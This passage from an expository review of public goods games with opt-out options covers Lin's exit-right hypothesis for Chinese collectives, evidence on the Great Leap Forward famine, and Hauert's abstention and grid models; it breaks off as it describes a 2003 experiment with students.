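where s is the strength of selection, set at 100. A defector who happens to compare payoffs with the newcomer would copy the newcomer about 99% of the time in the first case and about 62% of the time in the second. With no difference in payoffs, the figure would be 50%.

Chen and colleagues found that as σ rose, OD-TFT and DO-OFT became more likely to take over populations that used other strategies, but other strategies also replaced them sooner. Of the values of σ they tried, 0.1 produced the most cooperation. Staying out should therefore be attractive enough to draw people away from mutual defection, but much less attractive than cooperating.

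### When attempts to leave fail

People can't always leave when they want to, because a contract may require notice or a departure may take effect only after a delay. Chen and colleagues modeled such obstacles by making each attempt to opt out fail with a fixed probability. When an attempt failed, the player repeated their previous action. Cooperation was high even when nine out of ten attempts failed, and it dropped below 50% only when the probability of failure was above 0.99.

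Failed exits make the punishment for defecting longer. The most successful strategies at a failure rate of 0.9 resembled OD-TFT: after a defection, everyone defected and then tried to leave. Under most of the top 50 strategies, a player who got out stayed out while the others kept trying, and everyone resumed contributing once at least two had succeeded. With three players, this takes about eight rounds on average. Most of the strategies ranked from 51 to 100 resumed cooperation as soon as one person got out, which takes about four rounds. The original defector earns little or nothing in the meantime, so defecting is even less attractive than when everyone can leave freely.

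However, accidental defections also trigger long punishments, and the harm eventually becomes too great. If 99% of attempts fail, the same strategies need about 34 or 83 rounds to restore cooperation. At the error rate in the simulations, someone in a cooperating group of three defects by accident about once every 67 rounds, so a group could spend much of its time recovering from mistakes.

The result weakens the claim that cooperation depends on being able to leave at will. In this model, players benefit from having an exit even if they rarely manage to use it, as long as they can eventually coordinate on returning. A group may keep most of the benefit if it makes leaving slow, but it loses the benefit if leaving becomes practically impossible.

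### Compulsory groups with longer memories

Players in the compulsory groups in these simulations remembered only one round, so they could not use the two-round version of all-or-none. That strategy deters defection slightly better than OD-TFT does, because the defector receives a payoff of 0 in both rounds of punishment. The conditions under which the two strategies deter defection become the same as σ approaches zero.

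In larger groups, this difference can determine whether cooperation is stable. With five players and σ still at 0.10, the strategies that use opting out need r to be at least 1.41, while two-round all-or-none needs only 1.36. So at r = 1.4, a compulsory group of five with two rounds of memory could sustain cooperation where OD-TFT and DO-OFT would fail.

Populations also don't always need the ability to opt out to escape defection. Hilbe and colleagues began their two-player simulations with everyone defecting, and players who remembered two rounds still reached substantial cooperation when its benefit was high enough. Their results aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, who used much stronger selection and a higher error rate. A fairer test would put players who must participate and remember two rounds into the same simulation as players who can opt out and remember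 one.

The exit may still have an advantage in such a test, because it could make a suitable strategy easier for a population to find. In the two-player game, one round of memory and three actions allow 729 strategies, of which seven belong to OD-TFT or DO-OFT, so a random newcomer has about a 1 in 104 chance of using one of them. With two rounds of memory and no exit, Hilbe and colleagues found only four strategies equivalent to two-round all-or-none, or 1 in 16,384. People who can reason about the game may not need trial and error, but the difference could matter for animals or people who mostly copy others. Chen and colleagues suggest that having more actions available may help explain cooperation among animals with limited cognitive abilities.

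OD-TFT is also weaker when players care less about later rounds than about the present one, because the gain from defecting comes immediately while much of the penalty comes two rounds later. In the running example, OD-TFT deters defection only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.82. The minimum is 0.84 for DO-OFT, because the defector sooner receives the 0.10 for staying out, 0.76 for two-round all-or-none in a compulsory group, and only 0.57 for grim trigger. If δ is the chance of another round, OD-TFT requires a game that lasts nearly six rounds on average, compared with a little over two for grim trigger.

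Changing the optional strategy can't remove this disadvantage completely. A player who is free to stay out can always secure σ, so the others can't threaten anyone with less than 0.10 per round in the long run, whereas in a compulsory game they can threaten 0. No strategy can therefore make full cooperation an equilibrium in the optional game unless δ is at least 0.64. For players who never make mistakes and can remember whether anyone has ever defected, the right to sit out a round makes cooperation slightly harder to sustain.

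## The right to leave for good as a threat against shirking

Members who sit out a round leave the group intact, but members who can leave for good can threaten to end it. The economist Justin Lin argued that this threat had kept farm collectives in China productive, and that output collapsed once the government took away the right to leave. Critics thought that such a right would mostly protect shirkers, who defect by working less than they promised. Both sides contributed to a 1993 symposium in the *Journal of Comparative Economics*, but they were thinking partly of different kinds of shirker.

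### Lin's argument

During the 1950s, Chinese farm households pooled their land and labour and shared the harvest. An, Li and Yang (2001) report in *China's Great Leap* that about 60% of rural households had joined some form of collective by the end of 1954. The smallest were mutual-aid teams of fewer than ten households, and the largest had more than 100. In 1958 the government merged the cooperatives into 26,500 people's communes with thousands of households each. This was part of the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake British industry within 15 years. Grain output fell by 15% in 1959 and by another 16% in 1960. Estimates of deaths in the resulting famine range from about 18 million to 30 million.

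Farming this way is a public goods game. A household that weeds more carefully does all the extra work but gets only its share of the extra grain. In 1954 the average production unit had 22 households, so an equal share would have been less than 5%.

Lin (1990) argued in *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961* that because farm work is hard to supervise, a collective has to rely on a self-enforcing contract, a promise that members keep because they would lose more later by breaking it than they would gain now. Members don't need to watch one another, because everyone can see the size of the harvest. If it is too small, the hard-working households can withdraw and farm alone. The collective then falls apart and the shirkers also lose the gains from farming on a larger scale, so a household that foresees this will work even if it would rather shirk.

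According to Lin, farmers lost the right to withdraw in the autumn of 1958. Hard workers could no longer leave if others shirked. Without that threat to enforce the promise of effort, productivity collapsed. Lin described the change as one from a repeated game to a one-time game.

That description is odd by the usual definition, because households in a commune kept meeting every season and so were still playing a repeated game. They could still respond to shirking by working less themselves. Lin seems to have meant that households free to leave decide each season whether to continue, while those that cannot leave never face that decision again. The critics' argument depends largely on the retaliation still available to people who cannot leave.

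### How leaving cushions the punishment

In a 1988 model, the economist Bentley MacLeod showed that team members can keep effort high by threatening to shirk if others do, provided they can observe total output and few of them leave. The threat is weaker if a shirker can move on, so high exit costs help sustain effort in the model. MacLeod (1993), in *The Role of Exit Costs in the Theory of Cooperative Teams*, and Dong and Dow (1993), in *Does Free Exit Reduce Shirking in Production Teams?*, applied this reasoning to Lin's hypothesis. Liu, another contributor to the symposium, called this kind of punishment "retaliatory shirking".

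The objection is easy to put into a formula. Let v be what a member earns per round when everyone cooperates, d what a member earns by defecting while the others cooperate, and p what that member earns in every later round as punishment. Under grim trigger in a compulsory group, p is 0. For any p, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

v/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − p).

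Members have to be more patient when the payoff outside the group is higher. In the three-player example, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.64 if a punished player can fall back on σ = 0.10, to 0.73 if σ = 0.20, and to 0.84 if σ = 0.30.

An exit fee, by contrast, can make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that δ is 0.60, which is too low for cooperation when exit is free. Contributing forever is worth 1.00, while defecting once and then leaving to receive σ each round is worth 1.08. A one-off exit fee of 0.14, less than the income from two rounds outside, lowers the second figure to 1.00, so a player no longer gains by defecting. A player stuck among defectors would still pay the fee to leave, since receiving σ forever is worth 0.25 at this δ.

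Another problem with Lin's threat is that it doesn't strengthen the deterrent if all members are alike and can carry out permanent mutual defection. They will walk out only if they expect to earn more outside than in a group where everyone shirks. But then the shirker also earns more outside, so breaking up the group is a milder punishment than staying and shirking together. If they would earn less outside, breaking up would hurt the shirker more, but no one would want to leave.

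### When a walkout is the better threat

The threat of permanent mutual defection may not be believable, though. After a season of retaliation, Ana, Ben and Dan would all gain by calling it off and starting again. If Dan expects the others to forgive him after one round, he will defect however patient he is, since a single round of mutual defection is too light a penalty at r = 1.4. A break-up can be harder to reverse, because the households may have divided the land and sold the shared animals. If it is final, the threat to leave works whenever δ is at least 0.64, even when the threat to shirk in return fails. Macleod noted in the symposium that conclusions about exit could change once theorists ask whether members would renegotiate a punishment. The same problem can affect Lin's threat, because households that have left also have a reason to set up the collective again.

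Members may also differ in how much they dislike work and how well they would do alone. Suppose the households of Ana, Ben and Dan share a harvest equally, and each gets 7 baskets of grain if all work hard, 6 if one shirks and 4 if all shirk. Hard work is as unpleasant to Ana and Ben as losing 2 baskets, and to Dan as losing 2.8. On their own, Ana and Ben could each make the equivalent of 4.5 baskets after allowing for effort. Dan is a bad farmer and would make only 1.

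| | Ana or Ben | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| All three work hard | 5 | 4.2 |
| This household shirks, the others work hard | 6 | 6 |
| All three shirk | 4 | 4 |
| This household farms alone | 4.5 | 1 |
| δ needed if the others respond by shirking | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| δ needed if the team breaks up | 0.67 | 0.36 |

If nobody can leave, Dan is the hardest to deter from shirking because he doesn't mind an idle team very much, and all three work hard only if δ is at least 0.90. If they can leave, Ana and Ben would go rather than share with shirkers, since they prefer farming alone, so Dan has a lot to lose by shirking. Ana and Ben are then harder to deter than Dan, but a δ of 0.67 is enough to keep all three working hard.

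If hard work cost Dan 3.2 baskets instead of 2.8, he would get 3.8 from a hard-working team and 4 from an idle one. The others could not then deter him from shirking by shirking in return, but the threat of a break-up would still work with δ at 0.44. Lin's reply in the 1993 symposium relied on members of this type, who like shirking best, working in the collective second best and farming alone least. Lin maintained that a collective with such members cannot sustain high effort without a right to leave. In this example, though, Dan's hard work adds only 3 baskets to the harvest and costs him the equivalent of 3.2, so the team would do better to ask less of him.

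### Gains from scale

In Dong and Dow's model, a farm has to cover a fixed set-up cost before it produces anything, and the members of a team share this cost. In an example with ten identical households, the set-up cost is F, each unit of effort produces 20 units of grain, and an effort of e is as unpleasant as losing e² units of grain. A household farming alone does best with an effort of 10, and a team does best if all its members do the same. A household that shirks in the team lowers its effort to 1.

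Farming alone is then worth 100 − F. A hard-working team gives each member 100 − F/10, and a team of shirkers gives each 19 − F/10. A single shirker in an otherwise hard-working team gets 181 − F/10. If members punish shirking by shirking in return, δ must be at least 0.50 to sustain hard work, whatever F is. If they punish it by breaking up the team, δ must be at least 81/(81 + 0.9F).

| Set-up cost F | Value of farming alone | Value of a team of shirkers | δ needed with a break-up |
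|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 40 | 13 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.49 |

Large gains from scale make a break-up more frightening, as Lin supposed, but they also make members less likely to leave. Once F passes 90, a break-up would be the harsher punishment, but each household would then rather stay in a team of shirkers. The same break-up can be attractive to the people who threaten it and harmful to the person they threaten only if members differ, as Ana and Dan do.

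Team size also matters in this model. With three households, a break-up is the harsher punishment when F is above 67. With 100 households, F must be above 99, and nobody can farm alone profitably once F exceeds 100. Dong and Dow therefore concluded that large teams get more effort by restricting exit whenever private farming is viable. They concluded the same about teams whose members have similar tastes for leisure and gain only moderately from scale. Communes with thousands of households were very large teams, so the model gives little support to the idea that a right to leave would have kept their members working.

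### Two kinds of shirker

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides had different shirkers in mind. MacLeod, like Dong and Dow after him, considered a worker who shirks for a season and then quits. Lin's shirker wants to stay and live off the others for years. An exit cost deters the first kind of shirker but protects the second, because it keeps the hard workers from leaving. Putterman and Skillman (1992), in *The role of exit costs in the theory of cooperative teams*, had already tried to fit both arguments into one model, in which a team's ability to enforce effort depends on the cost of leaving.

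Ideally, a collective would charge shirkers for leaving and let everyone else leave for free, but if members can see only the total harvest, they can't tell who shirked.

An agent-based simulation from 2016 tested the two arguments in Dong and Dow's model, using simulated households that differed in how much they disliked work, how productive they were and how patient they were. The right to leave lowered the δ that teams needed when some households preferred shared shirking to shared work, and shared work to farming alone. Restricting exit lowered the required δ when households were fairly similar and set-up costs were modest, or when teams were large. Both sides were therefore right under their own assumptions. The simulation could hardly have settled more than that, since it measured deterrence with the theorists' own formula and contained no data from actual farms.

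It did show a side effect that the theoretical argument had mostly overlooked, which was that productive households tended to leave when they were free to. Average effort across all households was higher than with restricted exit, because those who left worked hard on their own land. Effort within the remaining teams was lower, so free exit would look like a failure if judged by those teams alone. Average well-being was about the same in both cases.

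*Voluntary versus Enforced Team Effort* has since reported that two-person teams in experiments cooperated more when people could choose to work alone, but this is weak evidence about communes, which are much larger.

### Whether farmers could leave before 1958

Lin's explanation requires that farmers had a usable right to leave until the autumn of 1958 and then lost it. Kung (1993) disputed this in *Transaction costs and peasants′ choice of institutions*, arguing that officials did not respect the supposed right before 1958. Kung also argued that collectives monitored work closely, which Lin had thought too difficult. If Kung is right, the early collectives can't have depended on the threat of withdrawal.

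In 1999, An and colleagues had survey teams consult archives and local experts in each province to find out, year by year, whether provincial regulations had allowed farmers to withdraw. Of the 25 provinces in the sample, five had no right of exit in 1955, 15 had none in 1957 and 1958, and 16 had none in 1959.

This timing fits Lin's argument poorly. Ten provinces abolished the right in 1956 and 1957, but national grain output rose slightly in 1957 and again in 1958. Only one province abolished it between 1958 and 1959, when output began to collapse. In nine provinces farmers kept the right on paper throughout the famine. However, the survey may have missed the change Lin had in mind, because local officials could have stopped families from leaving communes even where provincial rules allowed it. Some of the answers also relied on what people remembered after 40 years.

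Kung and Putterman (1997), in *China's collectivisation puzzle*, suggested another reason why productivity didn't fall earlier. Households may have kept organising their own farm work until 1958, even though the collectives owned the property. If so, the free-rider problem barely existed before the communes, and the good harvests of the mid-1950s aren't evidence that a right to leave had solved it. The communes would then have created the problem and abolished the right at about the same time, which would make it very hard to separate the two effects.

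### Other causes of the collapse

The Great Leap Forward would have reduced harvests even if every household had worked as hard as it could. According to An and colleagues, the agricultural workforce shrank by 38 million between 1957 and 1958 as the government moved people into industry and construction. Officials also believed wildly inflated harvest reports and took 64 million tons of grain from farmers in 1959, up from 46 million in 1957, although the harvest had shrunk. The grain left per person in the countryside fell from 273 kg in 1957 to 182 kg in 1960. People surviving on so little were often too weak to plant or harvest the next crop.

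An and colleagues tested these explanations together, using provincial data on grain output from the 1950s to 1977. When they controlled for ordinary inputs, the weather and how farms were organised, output was about 6% lower where farmers had no official right to leave. When they also accounted for grain left over from previous harvests, the diversion of labour into steelmaking and the doubtful 1958 figures, the estimated loss fell to under 3% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

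That is weaker evidence against Lin than it may seem, because the fuller analysis covered 17 provinces instead of 23 and began in 1956, so it included fewer changes in exit rights. Its result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 4%. But even the earlier estimate of 6% would not make the loss of exit rights the main cause of the fall in grain output. Output in the sample fell by about 21% between 1957 and 1960, so if every province had abolished the right in those years, the change would explain roughly a quarter of the decline.

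An and colleagues attributed 52% of the decline to excessive grain procurement and the hunger that followed, and 29% to the diversion of resources from farming. Communal kitchens and other radical policies accounted for 17.5% and bad weather for 16%, while more fertiliser and irrigation offset some of the losses. Li and Yang's published version of the research, *The Great Leap Forward*, lowered the combined share of procurement and diversion from about 80% to 61%. That leaves a larger share for other causes, possibly including weaker incentives, but planning failures still explain most of the decline.

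### The long stagnation

Lin's case looks stronger over a longer period. In *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, Lin and Yang (1998) stressed that the hypothesis was about farm output and that the famine had other causes too, including a rationing system that favoured cities. Their main evidence was total factor productivity, the amount produced from a given quantity of land, labour and other inputs. This productivity dropped suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until 1978.

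Hunger and diverted labour could explain much of the initial drop, because productivity estimates based on the number of workers don't account for workers being weak or busy making steel. They explain the later years less well, since by 1966 rural people had slightly more grain per head than in 1957. The size of the communes doesn't explain the stagnation either, as Lin and Yang pointed out, because the government soon returned production to small teams. The average unit shrank from 2,675 households in 1958 to 41 in 1962, but productivity still didn't recover. Compulsory team farming did persist, and An and colleagues accepted that their study may have understated its harm, since nearly all the years they examined fell within the collective period.

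Farmers left the collectives only about two decades after the communes began. Under the household responsibility system, families farmed their own plots and kept what remained after meeting their obligations. Sun and Chen report in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* that about 1% of production teams had switched to this system by the end of 1979, and 98% by the end of 1983. Lin and Yang cite estimates that the change raised productivity by 20% or 32%, and regard these gains as indirect support for the exit-right hypothesis.

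Other things changed at the same time. In 1979 the government raised the average price it paid for crops by 22%, and the price for sales above the quota by 41%. Farmers also gained access to more fertiliser and better seed. In a 1992 study, Lin compared provinces that switched at different times and credited household farming with about half of the growth in agriculture between 1978 and 1984. Xu, a critic, found that the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used the previous year's adoption rate to avoid counting switches made after the harvest. Provinces may also have switched early because of how their farms were already doing. To address this, Sun and Chen used earlier bad weather to predict when provinces would switch, and found a larger positive effect than the conventional method gave.

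Even if Sun and Chen are right, their result doesn't show that a right to leave makes a collective succeed. The reform gave each family the proceeds of its own extra effort, which removes most of the free-rider problem whether or not anyone can threaten to leave. In Lin's theory, the threat succeeds when people stay and work hard together, but after 1979 nearly every team gave up collective farming. A direct test would need teams that kept sharing the harvest after their members became free to leave, and by the end of 1983 very few teams still shared a harvest.

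## How abstention shrinks groups and restores the return to contributing

Lin's farmers could threaten shirkers because they expected to go on farming together. In the 2002 model of Hauert and colleagues, strangers meet only once and choose their strategies beforehand, so they cannot make such threats. Cooperators survive anyway because abstention makes groups smaller, and in a small enough group, contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

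### Three strategies that displace one another

Suppose each game has six invited players, a contribution costs 1, the pot grows by a factor of r = 3.6, and staying out pays σ = 1. If everyone cooperates, each player earns 2.60. A defector among five cooperators earns 3.00, so defectors spread. When nearly everyone defects, participants earn close to nothing while abstainers earn 1, so abstainers spread.

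When nearly everyone abstains, usually at most one of the six is willing to play, and a lone player gets 1, the same as an abstainer. Occasionally two are willing. Two cooperators earn 2.60 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0.80 and the defector 1.80, but the defector would have earned 2.60 by contributing. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors, and they also do better than abstainers unless almost everyone they meet is a defector. As cooperators spread, groups grow and defecting again earns more than contributing.

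Each of the three strategies beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, an earlier analysis by the same researchers (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001), traces the idea to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A hunter can help the party, share the meal without helping, or go off alone after a hare.

### How many people must stay out

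With r at 3.6, the gain from contributing instead of defecting depends on how many people take part.

| Participants | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from contributing | +0.80 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.40 |

Players commit themselves before they know the size of the group, so what matters is the average over all the sizes they may meet. If n people receive an invitation and a share z of the population abstains, a cooperator's average payoff exceeds a defector's by

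(r/n)(1 − z^n)/(1 − z) − 1 − (r − 1)z^(n − 1).

The first term is the average return on a contribution, and the 1 is its cost. The last term removes the cases in which nobody else participates, since a lone player gets σ whether or not they chose to contribute.

| Share of the population that abstains | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff minus defector's | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.03 | +0.23 | +0.36 | +0.17 |

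Cooperators break even when about 42% of people abstain, even though a participant's group then averages about four people, a size at which contributing loses money. This happens because the large gain in groups of two makes up for small losses in several bigger groups. The advantage shrinks again when almost everyone abstains, since most people who want to play can't find a partner.

Whether contributing raises a player's payoff depends only on r, the number of people invited and the number who stay away. The formula does not include σ or the number of defectors.

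### Simpson's paradox

A defector always earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in the same group. Cooperators can still earn more on average across groups, because everyone earns more in groups with more cooperators. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

If half of the participants are cooperators and groups of three form at random, with r = 3.6, every eight groups will on average include the following.

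| Group | Number of groups | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperators | 1 | 2.60 | |
| Two cooperators, one defector | 3 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| One cooperator, two defectors | 3 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Three defectors | 1 | | 0 |
| Average over all eight groups | | 1.40 | 1.20 |

Defectors earn more than cooperators in all six mixed groups, but cooperators earn 0.20 more overall because only defectors ever end up in groups where nobody contributes.

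Hauert and colleagues illustrate the paradox with two groups of ten and an r of 5. One group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn nothing, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.40 and defectors 1.60. The example could mislead readers about the model, because random sampling seldom produces groups this lopsided. In randomly formed groups of ten, cooperators would earn 0.50 less than defectors on average. Under random sampling, cooperators can come out ahead only in small groups, where a player's own contribution makes up a large part of the pot.

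### Why r must be above 2

Any group that plays has at least two participants, so a contribution of 1 returns at most r/2 to the contributor. If r is 2 or less, this return never exceeds the contribution, however many people abstain. If r is above 2, the return exceeds the contribution in groups of two, and most groups are pairs when enough people abstain.

Below the limit, the population keeps returning to a state in which nobody takes part. That state is fragile too. Two cooperators who happen to meet earn more than σ, so a small disturbance can set off a brief burst of cooperation, which defectors then exploit until everyone leaves again.

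Above the limit, all three strategies earn σ at a certain mixture, which in the example is about 42% abstainers, 22% cooperators and 35% defectors. The population circles around this mixture without settling there. Each loop returns to the mixture the population started from, and its size depends on that starting mixture. Cooperators become rare during part of each loop but never disappear.

Hauert and colleagues proved this for a very large population in which people occasionally compare themselves with someone chosen at random and copy that person with a probability proportional to how much more that person earns. If people instead always switch to whichever strategy currently earns the most, the cycles die down and the population approaches the mixture. The researchers also simulated 5,000 players who copied anyone earning more, however small the difference, and found steady oscillations.

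The closed loops require an infinite population. Hauert (2003) reports in *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that in a finite population with the proportional rule, the cycles spiral outwards until only one strategy is left. Under this rule, cooperation then keeps coming back only if players occasionally try a missing strategy, as an experiment or by mistake.

### More valuable goods, fewer cooperators

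Each contribution adds r − 1 to the group's total earnings, so participants earn on average r − 1 times the share of participants who cooperate. At the mixture where all strategies do equally well, this average must equal σ, so the share who cooperate is σ/(r − 1). The average share over a whole cycle is the same, which is 38% when r = 3.6 and σ = 1.

A more valuable public good therefore lowers the proportion of participants who contribute to it. The next table shows the mixture for groups of six with σ = 1.

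| r | Abstainers | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 83% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 67% |
| 3.0 | 57% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| 3.6 | 42% | 22% | 35% | 38% |
| 4.5 | 25% | 21% | 53% | 29% |
| 5.4 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 23% |

As r rises from 2.2 to 3, the share of cooperators in the population doubles. Above 3, nearly all the people who join because of the better returns are defectors. Contributing becomes worthwhile in every group, and cooperation becomes stable, only when r reaches the number of people invited.

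The 2001 analysis also recommends increasing cooperation by inviting fewer people or by making it more attractive to stay out. In the example, doubling σ to 2 would double the proportion of cooperators among participants to 77%, without changing how many people abstain.

Inviting more people mostly adds abstainers. With r = 3.6 and six people invited, an average of 3.5 take part at the mixture. With 100 invited, 97% abstain and about three take part. The groups that produce something stay small, so the model doesn't explain how 100 strangers could maintain a good together. Hauert and colleagues conclude that cooperation can survive in sizeable groups, which is true only if size means the number of people invited.

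### No lasting gain

Over a full cycle, the average payoff is σ, which is what everyone would earn if the public good didn't exist. Under the copying rule, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average and shrinks when it earns less. After a full cycle, each strategy is as common as it was at the start, so its average payoff over the cycle must equal the population's. Abstainers always earn σ, so the population's average must also be σ.

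In the example, people earn 1 in the long run, compared with 2.60 under full cooperation. They would earn 0 in the compulsory game, where defectors would take over, and the same 1 by abstaining. Hauert and colleagues named their mechanism after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, in whose country people must run as fast as they can to stay where they are.

The option to stay out prevents a collapse into universal defection and keeps some people contributing. But it doesn't make anyone better off than a person who never joins, because any such advantage attracts more participants. Groups then grow, defection becomes profitable again, and the advantage disappears.

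### When people are absent by accident

Ginsberg and Fu (2017), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, separated the effect of smaller groups from the effect of choosing to stay away. In their model everyone agrees to play, but each player has a fixed probability of missing the game, for example because of illness or a flooded road. The higher this probability, the lower the r at which natural selection favours cooperators.

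The mechanism works even if nobody chooses to leave. In a large population, the condition above applies, with the probability of absence in place of the share of abstainers. If six people are invited to each game, contributing earns more than free-riding at r = 3.6 when people miss more than 42% of games, at r = 3 when they miss more than 57%, and at r = 2.5 when they miss more than 73%.

Accidental absence can work better than voluntary abstention, since people who are absent by chance don't come back when the game becomes attractive. Cooperators keep their advantage however common they are, and no cycle begins. Suppose people miss half of all games at r = 3.6 and receive 1 for each game they miss. If everyone cooperates when present, the average payoff is about 1.8, well above the 1 that people get when they can choose whether to play.

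The advantage may not last if abstention can evolve. Ginsberg and Fu studied this in two-player games where r is below 2, so players always get back less from their own contribution than they put in. Their analysis suggests that small changes in behaviour would gradually lead players to stop taking part, and to defect if they did take part. Cooperators could then reappear only by chance.

### Benefits that differ from person to person

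A mechanism that relies on shrinking groups can't help when an activity needs a fixed number of people, such as a sale between a buyer and a seller. Beraldo and Sugden (2015) raised this objection to Hauert and colleagues' model in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*. They proposed a different model for two anonymous players, in which the option to stay out leads to a lasting gain.

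In their game, a player who stays out gets 0. Someone who cheats a cooperator gains a, and the victim loses b. If both cheat, each loses c, which is less than b. The benefit of mutual cooperation varies at random, and each player knows only their own benefit when deciding. Sometimes that benefit is larger than a, and the player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat one. For example, when a buyer orders custom-made goods online, both sides can cheat, but sometimes one of them values the completed deal more than anything they could gain by cheating.

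Players cooperate if they benefit enough, and the rest either cheat or stay out. When many people cheat, cheating earns less than staying out, so some cheaters withdraw. The option to stay out therefore limits how common cheating can become.

Beraldo and Sugden simulated a case with a = 3, b = 4 and benefits spread evenly between 0 and 9. If c is 2.35, their formulas give an equilibrium in which people cooperate when their benefit is above about 5.1. About 43% of players cooperate, 55% cheat and 2% stay out. The average payoff is 0.36, compared with 0 for staying out. Someone whose benefit is just above 5.1 gains nothing by taking part, but cooperators with larger benefits do gain, and the presence of cheats doesn't eliminate this gain.

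In this example, however, the equilibrium with all three strategies is stable only when c lies between about 2.31 and 2.40. Below that range, populations that start near this equilibrium eventually end up with nobody taking part. Above the range, nobody stays out in equilibrium, but some people still cooperate and the average payoff is positive. The model also starts from an easier problem than the public goods game, because for some players cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator. Beraldo and Sugden accept this, and argue that many real problems of cooperation are less severe than the prisoner's dilemma.

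### Neighbours on a grid

People often deal with the same neighbours instead of random strangers. Hauert and colleagues modelled this by placing players on a square grid. Each game involved one player and the eight surrounding ones, and players copied neighbours who were doing better. Even when nobody can opt out, cooperators can survive on a grid if r is large enough. They form clusters in which they mostly meet one another, and only those at the edges lose much to defectors.

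On the grid with σ = 1, cooperators survived in the compulsory game only when r was above about 3.9, but in the optional game they survived whenever r was above 2. The limit for random strangers is also 2, but for a different reason. On the grid, r must be greater than σ + 1 so that full cooperation gives a higher payoff than staying out. If σ were 0.5, cooperators could survive on the grid at an r of 1.6, but a population of random strangers would still need an r above 2.

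Between these limits, waves of the three strategies travel across the grid. Defectors spread into clusters of cooperators, abstainers spread into areas full of defectors, and cooperators spread into areas of abstainers. Abstainers protect cooperators by replacing the defectors around them.

At low values of r, the average payoff on the grid fell below σ, so the players would have been better off without a public good. They also did worse than random strangers, probably because players on the grid can copy only what they see nearby. A defector surrounded by other defectors earns nothing, but keeps defecting until abstainers reach the neighbourhood.

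The upper limits depend on the details of the grid. In Szabó and Hauert's *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, each game involved a player and the four nearest neighbours. Cooperators needed an r of about 4.53 to survive in the compulsory game, while in the optional game all three strategies survived when r was between 2 and 4.60. Above 4.60, abstainers died out because staying out was no longer attractive.

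Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, reports that when groups of five formed at random among eight neighbours, abstainers disappeared at a multiplication factor of only 3.01, and defectors disappeared too above 3.68. Everyone was still free to abstain, but nobody did, so the population was in effect playing the compulsory game again.

In simulations on small grids, Szabó and Hauert found that when r was only slightly above 2, defectors were so rare that they could die out by chance. Cooperators then took over the whole grid. The option to stay out could therefore sometimes lead to full cooperation, although the researchers treated this as a side effect of using too few players.

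### Players who learn from their own results

In all these models except Beraldo and Sugden's, people copy others who earn more. Real people can't always see what others earn, and they may prefer to rely on their own experience. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced copying with Q-learning, a standard method for computer programs to learn by trial and error.

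Their 10,000 players stood on a grid and played in groups of five with σ = 1. Each player kept a separate score for every action in each of three situations: cooperators among the four neighbours outnumbered defectors, equalled them or were fewer. Players usually took the action with the highest score, but chose at random 1% of the time. After each round, they adjusted the score of the action they had taken, based on its payoff and the prospects it led to.

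The table compares the lowest r at which cooperators survived with the results for players who copy their neighbours, taken from Szabó and Hauert.

| How players learn | Compulsory game | Optional game |
|---|---|---|
| Copying successful neighbours | 4.53 | 2.00 |
| Q-learning | 3.29 | 2.02 |

Q-learners cooperate more readily than imitators when they have to take part, so the option to stay out affects them less, though it still lowers the threshold for cooperation considerably. Defectors never made up more than about a fifth of players in the optional game.

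There were no travelling waves, and cooperators didn't form clusters. At an r of about 2.1, players first learned to stay out because abstaining earned the most in a mixed population. Defectors nearly vanished, and contributing then began to earn more than staying out. This sequence resembles the cycle in the older models, but it happened mostly once, and the population then stayed close to a steady mixture of abstainers and cooperators. At r = 3.32, abstainers and defectors both became rarer, and cooperators eventually dominated. Cooperation failed to develop among players who forgot past experience quickly or considered only the next payoff.

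Unexpectedly, cooperation declined as r rose from 2.13 to 2.50, even though contributions had become more valuable. About half of the players still abstained, but defectors increased relative to cooperators. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to players wavering between defecting and abstaining, which made their neighbours' future payoffs harder to predict.

The model behind the optional game's low threshold doesn't require a lone participant to act as an abstainer. A cooperator whose four neighbours all stay out keeps the entire pot and earns r − 1, which is more than σ once r passes 2. Some of the cooperation just above that point may therefore be private investment, with the proceeds shared with nobody.

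It is also unclear whether imitation or reinforcement learning describes people better. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite experiments in which imitation could account for about 62% of people's choices. They add that the basic assumptions of reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, still need more direct tests on human behaviour.

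### An experiment with 280 students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested the rock-paper-scissors prediction on people in 2003. Semmann (2003) describes the experiment in full in *Human Cooperative Behavior*. 280 first-semester biology students at three German universities played in 20 groups of 14. Each student played anonymously, behind a partition, and began with €10.

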